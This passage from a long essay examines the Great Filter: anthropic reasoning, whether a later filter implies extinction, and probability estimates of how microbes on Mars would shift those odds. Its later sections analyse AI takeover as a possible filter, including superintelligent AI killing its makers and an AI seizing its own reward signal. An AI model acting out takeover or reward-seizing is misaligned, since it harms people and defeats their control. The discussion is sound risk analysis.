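A supporter of SIA might reply that one in three is the right figure for betting. If the experimenters tossed a fair coin and repeated the experiment many times, two-thirds of all wakings would be in long runs, and anyone who kept betting on the short run at even odds would lose money. Lacki answers that the experimenters' choice isn't random, so repeating the experiment would produce the same run every time, and there is no average over long and short runs to base the odds on.

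But the bets don't have to settle what we believe. You could think each run is equally likely and still refuse even odds on the short one, because if the run is long, you would make the losing bet twice. Anthropic decision theory, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also applies to expanding civilizations, works this way. It doesn't change the probabilities, but it accounts for how many copies of us are making the same decision.

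When we apply this to the filter, the pessimism largely stops affecting our decisions. A smaller q allows more civilizations like ours to exist, but gives each a smaller chance of a large future, and the two effects roughly cancel. People who care about the total good in the future could therefore give Grace's extra observers full weight in their choices without believing that humanity is doomed. Their estimate of the probability of a future filter would still start at 20%, and finding microbes on Mars would still raise it to 33%.

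## Could the filter lie ahead without our prospects being worse?

The Great Filter could lie ahead of us without threatening our lives, because it only has to stop us from spreading visibly among the stars. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would make a later filter more likely. We could conclude from this that humanity will probably never expand only if we also assume that we are typical of civilizations at our stage. Concluding that humanity will probably die out requires the further assumption that whatever stops those civilizations kills them.

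### From a later filter to extinction

We know from the silence only that no intelligent species expanded, but Bostrom assumes that almost all of them died out. He reasons that if almost all intelligent species die out before they can colonize space, we should expect to die out too, since we have no reason to think we will be luckier. He then writes that if the filter lies ahead, we must give up hope of colonizing the galaxy and fear that "our adventure will end soon".

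He defines an existential risk as anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, so some filters that humanity would survive also count. A world government that banned star travel forever would be one, even if people lived contentedly under it for a billion years. A law of nature that made star travel impossible arguably wouldn't count, because humanity would never have had that potential.

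*Disambiguating Doom*, a short online essay, gives other examples in which one of these outcomes occurs without another. A nuclear war could kill billions of people without stopping the survivors' descendants from settling other star systems. A permanent dystopia could ruin the future without humanity going extinct. And if people turned inward because they truly wanted to, humanity would never expand but might lose nothing of value.

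In *Beware Future Filters*, a 2010 blog post, Hanson showed that expansion is unlikely even if only a small part of the filter lies ahead. He started from more than 10²⁰ stars without a visible civilization, which implies a filter of at least 20 orders of magnitude. If a tenth of that, or two orders of magnitude, lies ahead, our chance of expanding is below 1%. So either humanity is more than 99% likely to stop every would-be colonist forever, or it probably won't survive long enough to face the choice. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Fermi paradox* gives another possibility, that interstellar travel is infeasible.

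Hanson argued in 1998 that such odds should worry even people who would rather humanity stayed at home. If there isn't even a one in a million chance that any of our descendants will leave, humanity probably won't survive long enough, or be free enough, for anyone to try. This is a good argument if star travel is possible. If it isn't, the odds would be low no matter how long humanity survived or how free people were.

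In the running example, finding microbes on Mars raises the probability of a future filter from 20% to 33%. Suppose half of the initial 20% belongs to barriers that would leave us unharmed. The probability of a catastrophic filter then rises from 10% to about 17%, an increase of about 7 percentage points instead of 13. The probability of a harmless barrier rises by the same amount, because microbes on Mars are equally likely whichever kind of barrier lies ahead.

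| Part of the future share that is harmless | Catastrophic filter before the find | Catastrophic filter after the find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Half | 10% | 17% |
| Nine-tenths | 2% | 3% |

These figures leave out ordinary bad luck, which could end humanity even if the whole filter were behind us. If we add a 10% risk of such bad luck wherever there is no catastrophic filter, the total chance of disaster in the middle row rises from 19% to 25%.

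### Could something harmless keep everyone at home?

How much of the future share is harmless depends on what could confine a civilization that survives. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* lists six kinds of limit:

- technological, if travel between stars is too difficult
- economic, if settlement costs too much
- political, if no government can hold together for as long as settlement takes
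- moral, if moral failings shorten the life of societies
- biological, if the settlers' genes deteriorate
- physical, if something restricts how fast a civilization can expand

The moral limit hardly counts as harmless, since it works by ending societies early. Haqq-Misra and colleagues add that any of these limits would have to apply in every planetary system, because a single exception would lead to a visibly settled galaxy. Bostrom makes the same point.

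Economic and political limits look weak under that condition, partly because each civilization has so long to change its mind. Bostrom notes that a delay of fifty thousand years would be too short to matter. Suppose each stay-at-home civilization has a 1% chance of launching colonists in any thousand years. After a million years, only about one in 23,000 would have launched none, and after ten million years almost all would have launched some.

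Hanson had a similar answer for the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who had proposed that civilizations either destroy themselves or give up territorial aggression, and so never build galactic empires. He objected that they gave no reason to expect this of almost every civilization. He knew of no evidence that peaceful groups colonize less than equally powerful aggressive ones. Even if some event made the urge to colonize rare, anyone who still had it would leave more descendants, and the urge would spread again. People who spent their lives in virtual reality would still want more matter and energy to run better computers.

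A limit set by physics could apply to every civilization. Hanson suggested, for example, that the space between stars might be much harsher than it looks. But a low top speed wouldn't be enough to stop civilizations from spreading, since even Bostrom's slower probes would have had ample time to cross the galaxy. Hanson also thought that slow, self-sufficient starships would be nearly feasible already if we were rich enough. A lower top speed would still make the filter somewhat smaller, because fewer civilizations could have reached us by now.

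Hanson's most optimistic and strangest suggestion is that advanced civilizations might find it easy to create "baby universes" with unlimited matter and energy. The process would prevent ordinary colonists from leaving the area, perhaps through an explosion the size of a supernova. The explanation would depend on how reliably the process stopped them.

The need to rule out exceptions also counts against catastrophes. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that 99% of civilizations destroying themselves would do little to explain the silence. Out of a million civilizations at our stage, ten thousand would be left to expand. So Bostrom's match is a reason to prefer barriers that nobody can get past, not a reason to prefer extinction to a harmless barrier. The clearest example of an impassable barrier is an impossibility in physics.

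Human extinction might not count as a filter, because it might only delay expansion into space. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson notes that Earth may support life for another 1.5 billion years. A disaster that killed every human, or even most multicellular life, would probably leave complex cells and sexual reproduction in place. Something as intelligent as humans could then evolve again and expand.

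This works against one-off disasters, but not against a disaster that every technological civilization brings on itself, because the next civilization would do the same. If each planet produced ten civilizations instead of one, each civilization's chance of expanding would need to be only ten times smaller, one order of magnitude out of 22, to explain the same silence.

Hanson came to worry about a different barrier, which he calls too much coordination. A world government might forbid anyone to leave, for fear that colonists would escape its control and eventually become more powerful than it was. The ban would act as a filter only if the government enforced it for as long as life lasted. Hanson thinks both this and the death of all life on Earth are unlikely, and he worries about them roughly equally.

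People could survive under such a government, although Bostrom includes permanent totalitarian rule among the existential risks. Whether we count it as harmless depends on how much we value freedom and the chance to expand, so the figure of one half in the example is partly a value judgement.

### How much does the silence show?

Finding alien microbes would affect our estimate of humanity's future only because we think the sky is empty. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) summarises several versions of that claim, as distinguished by the philosopher Milan Ćirković. The weakest is that there is no alien activity on Earth, and a slightly broader one is that there is none in the Solar System. Another is that no civilization in the Milky Way uses energy on the scale of a whole galaxy. The strongest is that there are no detectable traces of alien intelligence anywhere in the observable universe.

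*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) disputes the inference from the most modest version to the conclusion that aliens don't exist. It traces this argument to Michael Hart (1975) and Frank Tipler (1980), and argues that Fermi didn't share their view. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he ended NASA's SETI programme for the following year.

Aliens might exist without having come here if they settle the galaxy in patches. Some models of this use percolation theory, which also describes how liquid seeps through porous rock. In these models, each colony either founds more colonies or stops for good. If enough of them stop, the settled region has gaps, and Earth may lie in one. But *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that reasonable extensions of the theory undermine the claim that expansion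 has a built-in limit. For anyone who thinks the galaxy contains other civilizations, it favors the explanation that their probes are already in the Solar System and we haven't found them.

Neither idea explains why other galaxies look natural. But if we trusted the silence only for our own galaxy and its 10¹¹ planets, r, s and q would have to account for 11 orders of magnitude instead of 22. Under the uniform prior from the full Bayesian analysis, the chance that q is above 0.1 would then be about 17% before we found microbes and 9% afterwards. If we trust the silence of other galaxies too, those figures are 9% and 4.5%. Our prospects would be roughly twice as good in the first case, but finding microbes would still roughly halve them.

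We would learn much less about our future from finding microbes if civilizations could expand without being visible even from other galaxies. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention several proposals for undetectable technology. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon imagined a galaxy of "quasi-immortals", civilizations that have lasted so long on sustainable energy that we wouldn't recognise them. Others have suggested that advanced technology might resemble a natural biosphere, or that intelligence withdraws into something like a black hole. If these civilizations never spread, they are further examples of a harmless future filter. Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that a dangerous filter could still lie between us and that stage.

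Hanson considered how civilizations that do spread might be invisible. The structures that make the best use of a star could happen to leave its light looking natural, or astronomers could be badly wrong about what stars and galaxies are. Aliens might also have set aside everything we can see as a nature reserve. He thought such a reserve would need remarkable agreement across the universe and an effective way to punish anyone who broke it. The energy of one star might power an occasional signal that a civilization like ours could detect from anywhere in the observable universe, so a single dissenter could reveal the others.

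We can add unseen expanding civilizations to the running example as another explanation of the silence. Such civilizations could be common only if life starts easily, so finding microbes makes them more likely too. In the table, we assume that Mars is as likely to have life in this case as in the others where life starts easily. The other explanations share the remaining probability in the usual proportions of 40, 40 and 20.

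| Unseen civilizations before the find | Future filter before the find | Future filter after the find | Unseen civilizations after the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 94% |

For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that many unseen civilizations exist, finding microbes would mainly be evidence that they do. It would raise her probability of a future filter by only 2.5 percentage points. If half of her probability for a future filter is for harmless ones, her probability of a catastrophic filter would rise by little more than one point.

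Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give a separate reason not to worry. A very rare origin of life would already explain the silence, so we don't need ideas such as universal hiding or universal self-destruction. They argue that people take these ideas seriously only as explanations for the silence, not because they are plausible in themselves.

Finding microbes on Mars would count against the idea that life rarely begins, so anyone who had used that idea to explain the silence would have to take other explanations more seriously. Someone who had never accepted the silence as evidence that civilizations are rare would have much less to reconsider.

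### Is a late filter worse than an early one?

In his 2010 post *Very Bad News*, Hanson drastically raised his estimate of existential risk after reading Grace's argument that our existence is evidence for a later filter. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, replied that a late filter isn't bad news, because if humanity has to face a filter at some point, it is better to face it later.

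Wei Dai imagined a powerful being that will toss a fair coin, either one minute from now or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The chance of survival is the same either way, so you should prefer the late toss, which gives everyone at least five more years. But the being decides when to toss the coin by predicting which time you would choose if asked a day before the five years are up. By then you would have had almost all of the extra years, so you might prefer the early toss, which you would evidently have survived. Wei Dai thought you should still choose the late toss, because otherwise your later self would act against what you want now.

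His other example makes the temptation stronger. A million years ago, the being hid a doomsday device in the Solar System, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, the being did nothing. If it landed heads and the being predicted that you would press the button, the device will destroy Earth just after you press it. If it landed heads and the being predicted that you would refuse, the device destroyed Earth a million years ago.

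Suppose there is one universe for each result of the coin. Being willing to press the button adds a million years of life in the heads universe, where Earth lasts until you press instead of being lost a million years ago. It takes nothing from the tails universe, which continues either way. Pressing still looks mad, because it gives you an even chance of dying, whereas if you refuse, you know that you are safe, because you wouldn't be here if the coin had landed heads.

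Wei Dai concluded that we dislike late filters because we think about what we should expect to experience. We can dread a filter that lies ahead, but if an early filter stops observers from evolving, nobody is there to experience it. He preferred to judge all the possible universes from an outside view, in which a late filter just means that more life exists.

Hanson agreed that late filters are better from that viewpoint. But he replied that we already know we have passed every filter up to now, so it is discouraging to learn that the largest ones are still to come. He wanted information that would help him make choices for himself and his descendants.

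Suppose two universes each have a thousand planets with life. In the first, the filter comes early, so only one civilization reaches our stage, and it goes on to expand. In the second, the filter comes late, so a thousand civilizations reach our stage and one of them expands. The second universe is better, because it has just as many expanding civilizations and 999 others that reach our stage. But a civilization at our stage is certain to expand in the first universe and has one chance in a thousand in the second. Learning that we live in the second would be bad news about our future, even though it is the better universe.

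In Wei Dai's examples, we choose between an early toss and a late one before we know how either will land. After a discovery on Mars, we would be comparing a late toss with an early one that we had already won. He later conceded he might have been wrong to say that a late filter isn't bad news, because he wasn't sure what purpose calling news good or bad serves.

The disagreement makes little difference to what either would do. Wei Dai accepted that preparing for a late filter wastes resources in universes where the filter came early. But he argued the effort could still be worthwhile, because more civilizations like ours exist in universes with a late filter.

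### What should we do differently after a discovery?

Finding microbes wouldn't change where the filter is, so possible bad news is no reason to stop looking. Bostrom hoped that Mars would be sterile, but he still wanted probes to go there, because if it ever harboured life we might as well find out.

In 1998 Hanson advised taking every plausible route to disaster more seriously if the filter seemed to lie ahead. He suggested protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth, and being especially careful with physics experiments that might destroy the world. He also wanted more projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, so that some people might survive a catastrophe. By 2010 he was calling for more refuges and asking people to stop broadcasting to aliens.

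Preparing for a filter is harder when we don't know what kind it is. A refuge could save people from a war but would do little to protect them from a totalitarian world government. A stronger world government might prevent the war but then forbid expansion. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson says he doesn't know whether more world government or less would be safer. If the filter is a harmless physical barrier, we don't need to take precautions.

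Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that finding many planets with life and none with technology could inspire humanity to be the first to succeed. It could also persuade people that we are no better than average, so they stop trying to solve global problems together.

In the blog post *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman argues for the gloomier response. He begins with an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to collect him. If almost every civilization at our stage fails, almost none adopts a plan that works, so our adopting a plan is strong evidence that it will fail.

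Suppose a million civilizations have reached our stage and half of them built refuges. If refuges gave each of those a 1% chance of expanding, about five thousand would have expanded. We see none, so refuges can't work nearly that well. Shulman says that to trust a plan, we would have to be very confident that hardly any other civilization had adopted one as good. Knowing about the Great Filter isn't unusual enough to give us that confidence. Finding microbes wouldn't be unusual enough either, since many civilizations would find some if life started easily.

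Shulman accepts that a plan might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. If our chance of getting past a catastrophic filter were 1%, a refuge that doubled it would add one percentage point. If no such filter lay ahead and we faced only the ordinary 10% risk, a refuge that halved that risk would add five percentage points.

Refuges may therefore be worth slightly less after a discovery. If half of the future share is harmless, finding microbes lowers the probability that there is no catastrophic filter from 90% to 83%. A refuge adds five points to our chance of survival if there is no catastrophic filter and one point if there is, so its expected benefit falls from 4.6 points to 4.3.

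## Would a later filter point to AI or to some other technology?

Finding microbes on Mars would make every kind of future filter more likely in the same proportion, so it wouldn't point to any particular technology. The absence of visible alien civilizations does help us choose between them. An engineered plague that wiped out its makers would leave a quiet planet, but an artificial intelligence (AI) that wiped out its makers might spread among the stars, where we could see it. AI is therefore a weak explanation for why we see no one, although it could still be very dangerous to us.

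### What a technology would have to do

Bostrom argued that a technology could be the Great Filter only if virtually every sufficiently advanced civilization eventually discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. A collapse like that of the Roman Empire or the Maya wouldn't be enough, because the survivors could rebuild. A species on a much older planet could have collapsed and rebuilt a thousand times and still have reached us by now.

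In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argues that global warming couldn't be the filter even if it killed 900 million out of every billion civilizations, because some of the others would reach space. He dismisses nuclear war for the same reason.

The table applies these tests to several dangers from Bostrom's list. The last column matters because a future filter must also explain why we see no signs of technology elsewhere.

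| Danger | Would nearly every civilization face it? | Would it stop nearly all of them for good? | Would we see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes, sooner or later | No, some would be lucky | No |
| Nuclear war | Probably | Unlikely, since some would avoid it or recover | No |
| Engineered pathogen | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Unclear | Only if it never ended | No |
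| Physics experiment | Yes, if it is an obvious one to try | Yes, if it destroys the planet | Usually not |
| AI takeover | Probably | It might stop the makers but not the AI | Probably |

Nuclear war is a better candidate than an asteroid, since any civilization that studies physics for long enough will probably learn how to build the bomb. But Stuart Armstrong, in *The Great Filter isn't magic either* (2017), notes that nuclear war would have to destroy something like 99.999% of civilizations, and that every year without one makes this harder to believe. Suppose a civilization needs 300 years to get from its first nuclear weapons to its first starships, and only one in 100,000 succeeds. If the risk is constant, it must be about 3.8% a year, and a civilization would have less than a 5% chance of surviving its first 81 years with nuclear weapons, as humanity has. Bostrom's selection effect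 weakens this evidence, because only civilizations that have survived can observe their own record.

An engineered pathogen could do more lasting damage than a war, but it would have to reach every isolated group on nearly every planet. Permanent totalitarian rule would depend on surveillance technology that any advanced civilization could develop, but there is no obvious reason nearly all of them would end up under such rule.

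A disastrous physics experiment fits Bostrom's conditions best. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so every civilization might try the same experiment, and caution wouldn't help if there were no warning signs. But we have no independent reason to think such an experiment exists. We would also expect to see the damage if the accident set off a destructive process that spread through space more slowly than light.

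### Why uncertain dangers are more suspect than large ones

Armstrong imagines that we put the total risk of nuclear war at 10%, and then read a new paper. In one case, the paper shows that earlier work missed many important facts, and we lower our estimate to 5%. In the other, the paper uses a well-tested model with a lot of data, and we raise our estimate to 20%.

None of these percentages is nearly high enough to explain the silence, so nuclear war could be the filter only if our estimate is badly wrong. The paper that lowers the risk should make us more inclined to think it is. If earlier work missed so much, there may be more to find, and the true risk could still be close to 100%. The paper with the better model leaves much less room for such a large error.

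Armstrong concludes that anyone who fears a future filter should look at the dangers we understand least. That makes engineered pathogens more suspect, but not asteroids, because astronomers already have good estimates of the impact risk. Nobody has good estimates of the risk from superintelligent AI, so on this test alone it would be a leading candidate.

### The case for AI

The astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI may end almost every technical civilization within 100 to 200 years (*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, 2024). He assumes that they all develop AI early and later develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far surpasses its makers in intelligence.

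The danger begins before artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists, because rival groups would put AI into weapons, and decisions made at machine speed could turn a small conflict into a global nuclear war. Once ASI exists, it would no longer need its makers, who use energy and space that it could use for computing. Garrett suggests that it might kill them with an engineered virus.

Living on several planets would protect a civilization, because if disaster struck one planet, the others would survive and could learn from it. The civilization could also test advanced AI on individual planets without risking everyone. But AI advances mainly through better computing, while space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials and the harsh conditions of space. Garrett therefore expects civilizations, including ours, to develop advanced AI before they settle other planets.

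He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other factors, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way now sending out radio signals is 0.01 times their average lifetime in years. If that lifetime is 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two, so it's no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

Garrett notes that biologists suggest the chances of life and intelligence are many orders of magnitude lower, which would explain the radio silence even if AI played no part.

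If the optimistic values are right, short lifetimes explain the lack of radio signals better than they explain the lack of expanding civilizations. Those values imply that a new civilization appears in the Milky Way every hundred years. Over ten billion years, that makes 100 million civilizations in our galaxy, or about 10¹⁹ across 10¹¹ similar galaxies. If even one in a million of those escaped disaster and expanded, there would be 10¹³ expanding civilizations.

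### Wouldn't we see the AI?

An AI that spreads among the stars is an expanding civilization even if its makers are dead. The absence of any such civilization therefore counts against Garrett's scenario in which the makers die and their artificial superintelligence survives. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy, but he takes the absence as further evidence that something stops all civilizations early.

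Grace made this objection in a 2010 post titled *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. Hanson also wrote that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly superintelligent AI, "because that should be visible". He applied the same test to swarms of tiny self-copying machines and concluded that only a slowly spreading swarm could be a future filter.

Gregory Lewis developed Hanson's remark in the 2012 post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI), which also appears on his website as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). He argues that if the filter lies ahead, many civilizations have reached our stage and none has produced a visible AI, so AI is unlikely to be our main danger. By the same reasoning, anyone convinced that AI is the main danger should conclude that few civilizations have got this far and that most of the filter is behind us.

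Armstrong makes a related argument about timing in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). Since an AI could easily colonize the universe, the filter must stop civilizations before they can build one. If AI is easy to build, humanity could already have built one or could be about to, so the filter must be behind us. The argument overlooks the possibility that a disaster always strikes just before a civilization builds AI. But such a disaster would need a cause that nearly all civilizations meet at that point, even if they discover technologies in different orders.

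Researchers disagree about whether an AI would expand at all. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will leave more and more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in colonizing the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that expansion also has practical uses, such as research and keeping copies of a civilization's knowledge safe from local disasters. Expansion would also take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply within hours.

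Ivliev therefore places the filter before AI can run a growing industry in space. He expects any later expansion to be quiet, using small probes and modest amounts of material. That weakens the visibility objection, because we couldn't see small probes in other galaxies. He answers that some probes should have reached the Solar System, and that their absence is also evidence.

The failure to find alien probes in the Solar System is so far only weak evidence that there are none, because people have searched so little of it. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that we would struggle to tell a mined asteroid from a natural one, and that probes may have left artefacts buried on the Moon. But hard-to-detect probes can explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations only if no AI anywhere chose to do something more conspicuous.

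### Could an AI disaster stay out of sight?

An AI might destroy its makers and then stop. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes a gentler version, in which civilizations die out as their populations shrink, and their machines, which are only tools, don't carry on without them. It infers that machines never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the galaxy. But a probe doesn't have to be conscious to copy itself. And if almost no civilization has ever reached our stage, we can't infer what machines eventually become from the fact that we don't see any.

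An AI could also have a goal that it can achieve at home. For instance, if its makers trained it to maximize a reward signal, it might seize control of the signal and do nothing else, which is known as wireheading. Even then, it might expand to secure spare energy and early warning of threats. Garrett's figures imply 100 million civilizations in the Milky Way, and a single AI among them whose goal needed more matter could have filled the galaxy.

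The AI-assisted war that Garrett describes avoids this problem because it destroys the machines along with their makers. The war would have to come before AI can maintain itself without people, or the winning side's machines might outlast it. Faster decisions could make a nuclear war more likely, but like any other war, it would be the filter only if it were almost certain to happen and left practically no civilization able to recover.

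A commenter on Lewis's post suggests instead that AIs expand so fast that nobody sees them coming. If one crossed the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its expansion. Any surviving observers must live where no AI has arrived, and would probably see no sign of one. Another commenter replies that most civilizations with empty skies would then have arisen much earlier, before AIs had filled so much of space, so it would be surprising that we arose so late.

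We can estimate how fast AIs would have to expand for us to be unlikely to see them before they arrived. Suppose that expanding AIs have appeared at the same rate everywhere and at all times, and that we can ignore the expansion of the universe. Consider those that began long enough ago for their light to have reached us. If they travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, a share of 1 − v³ would be visible but not yet here. That share is 88% at half the speed of light but only 0.3% at 99.9% of it, in which case we should expect to see only one for about every 300 in the group.

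That difference accounts for only two and a half of the 22 orders of magnitude in the filter. To account for all 22, the AIs would have to travel within about one part in 10²² of the speed of light.

### What microbes show and what the silence shows

Microbes on Mars are equally likely whether AI or pathogens destroy civilizations, just as they are equally likely whether a future barrier is harmless or catastrophic. If AI made up a tenth of the probability of a future filter before the discovery, it still makes up a tenth afterwards.

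The silence is stronger evidence against AI than against the other candidates, because AIs that took over would often be visible themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 universes where civilizations like ours are common and nearly all of those civilizations fail. An AI takeover is the usual cause in 40 universes, and something else is in the other 60. In 4 of those 40, takeovers leave nothing that we could see. In the other 36, the sky would be full of AIs, so the silence rules them out. AI is the cause in 4 of the remaining 64 universes, so its share has fallen from 40% to about 6%.

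The one in ten figure is the chance that practically all takeovers are invisible. If each takeover separately had a one in ten chance of being invisible, nine-tenths would be visible, and AI couldn't be the filter.

In the running example, the 20% probability that the filter is in our future already takes the silence into account, so AI gets about 6% of that 20%, or 1.3% of the total probability. Finding microbes would raise the probability of a future filter to 33% and the probability that AI is the filter to 2.1%. The table shows how these figures change with the chance that AI takeovers are invisible.

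| Chance that takeovers are invisible | AI's share of the future filter | Total probability before the find | Total probability after the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 100% | 40% | 8% | 13% |

Someone who finds it quite plausible that probes would be quiet or that AIs would stay at home might choose the third row. Even then, most of the future share would belong to something other than AI.

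An estimate of 20% for a future filter is too high if it came from adding up possible disasters, including visible AI takeovers. Removing those takeovers would reduce the future's weight from 20 to 12.8 and leave the weight of the past steps at 80. The future share would then be 14% before we found microbes and 24% afterwards.

### Why this doesn't make AI safe

A technology could destroy us without being the Great Filter, because a filter has to stop nearly every civilization. Lewis imagines a universe where a planet has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving the development of superintelligent AI. AI would probably kill any civilization that arose there, but it would account for only one of the 101 orders of magnitude in the odds against a lifeless planet producing a civilization that survives AI.

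*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* bases its optimism partly on the assumption that humanity isn't special among the stars. If that were true, there would be many civilizations like ours, and the lack of visible AIs would suggest that AI takeovers are rare. But if the filter is behind us, humanity is extremely unusual and might be the first civilization in the observable universe to build advanced AI. In that case, we couldn't infer anything from the empty sky about how building advanced AI usually goes.

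We have to judge the danger from AI mainly by direct evidence, such as how AI systems behave and how well people can control them. New Space Economy (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These probabilities are far too small to account for the Great Filter, although the article says these risks define it.

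In the running example, suppose we directly estimate the risk of an AI takeover at one in ten if the filter is behind us. If the filter is ahead and isn't AI, we can treat the risk as zero, because so many civilizations would have reached our stage that even a small risk would have produced visible AIs. Before any find, there is an 80% chance that the filter is behind us, which contributes 8 percentage points to the takeover risk. The possibility that AI is the filter adds 1.3 points, for a total of about 9.3%. After we find microbes, these contributions become 6.7 and 2.1 points, for a total of about 8.8%.

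In this example, finding microbes would therefore slightly lower the estimated risk of an AI takeover, even though it would make AI more likely to be the filter. This is because the find would make a past filter less likely, and a past filter is what allows AI to be dangerous while the sky stays empty. The risk would fall by only half a percentage point, whereas changing the direct estimate from one in ten to one in five would raise the risk before the find by eight points.
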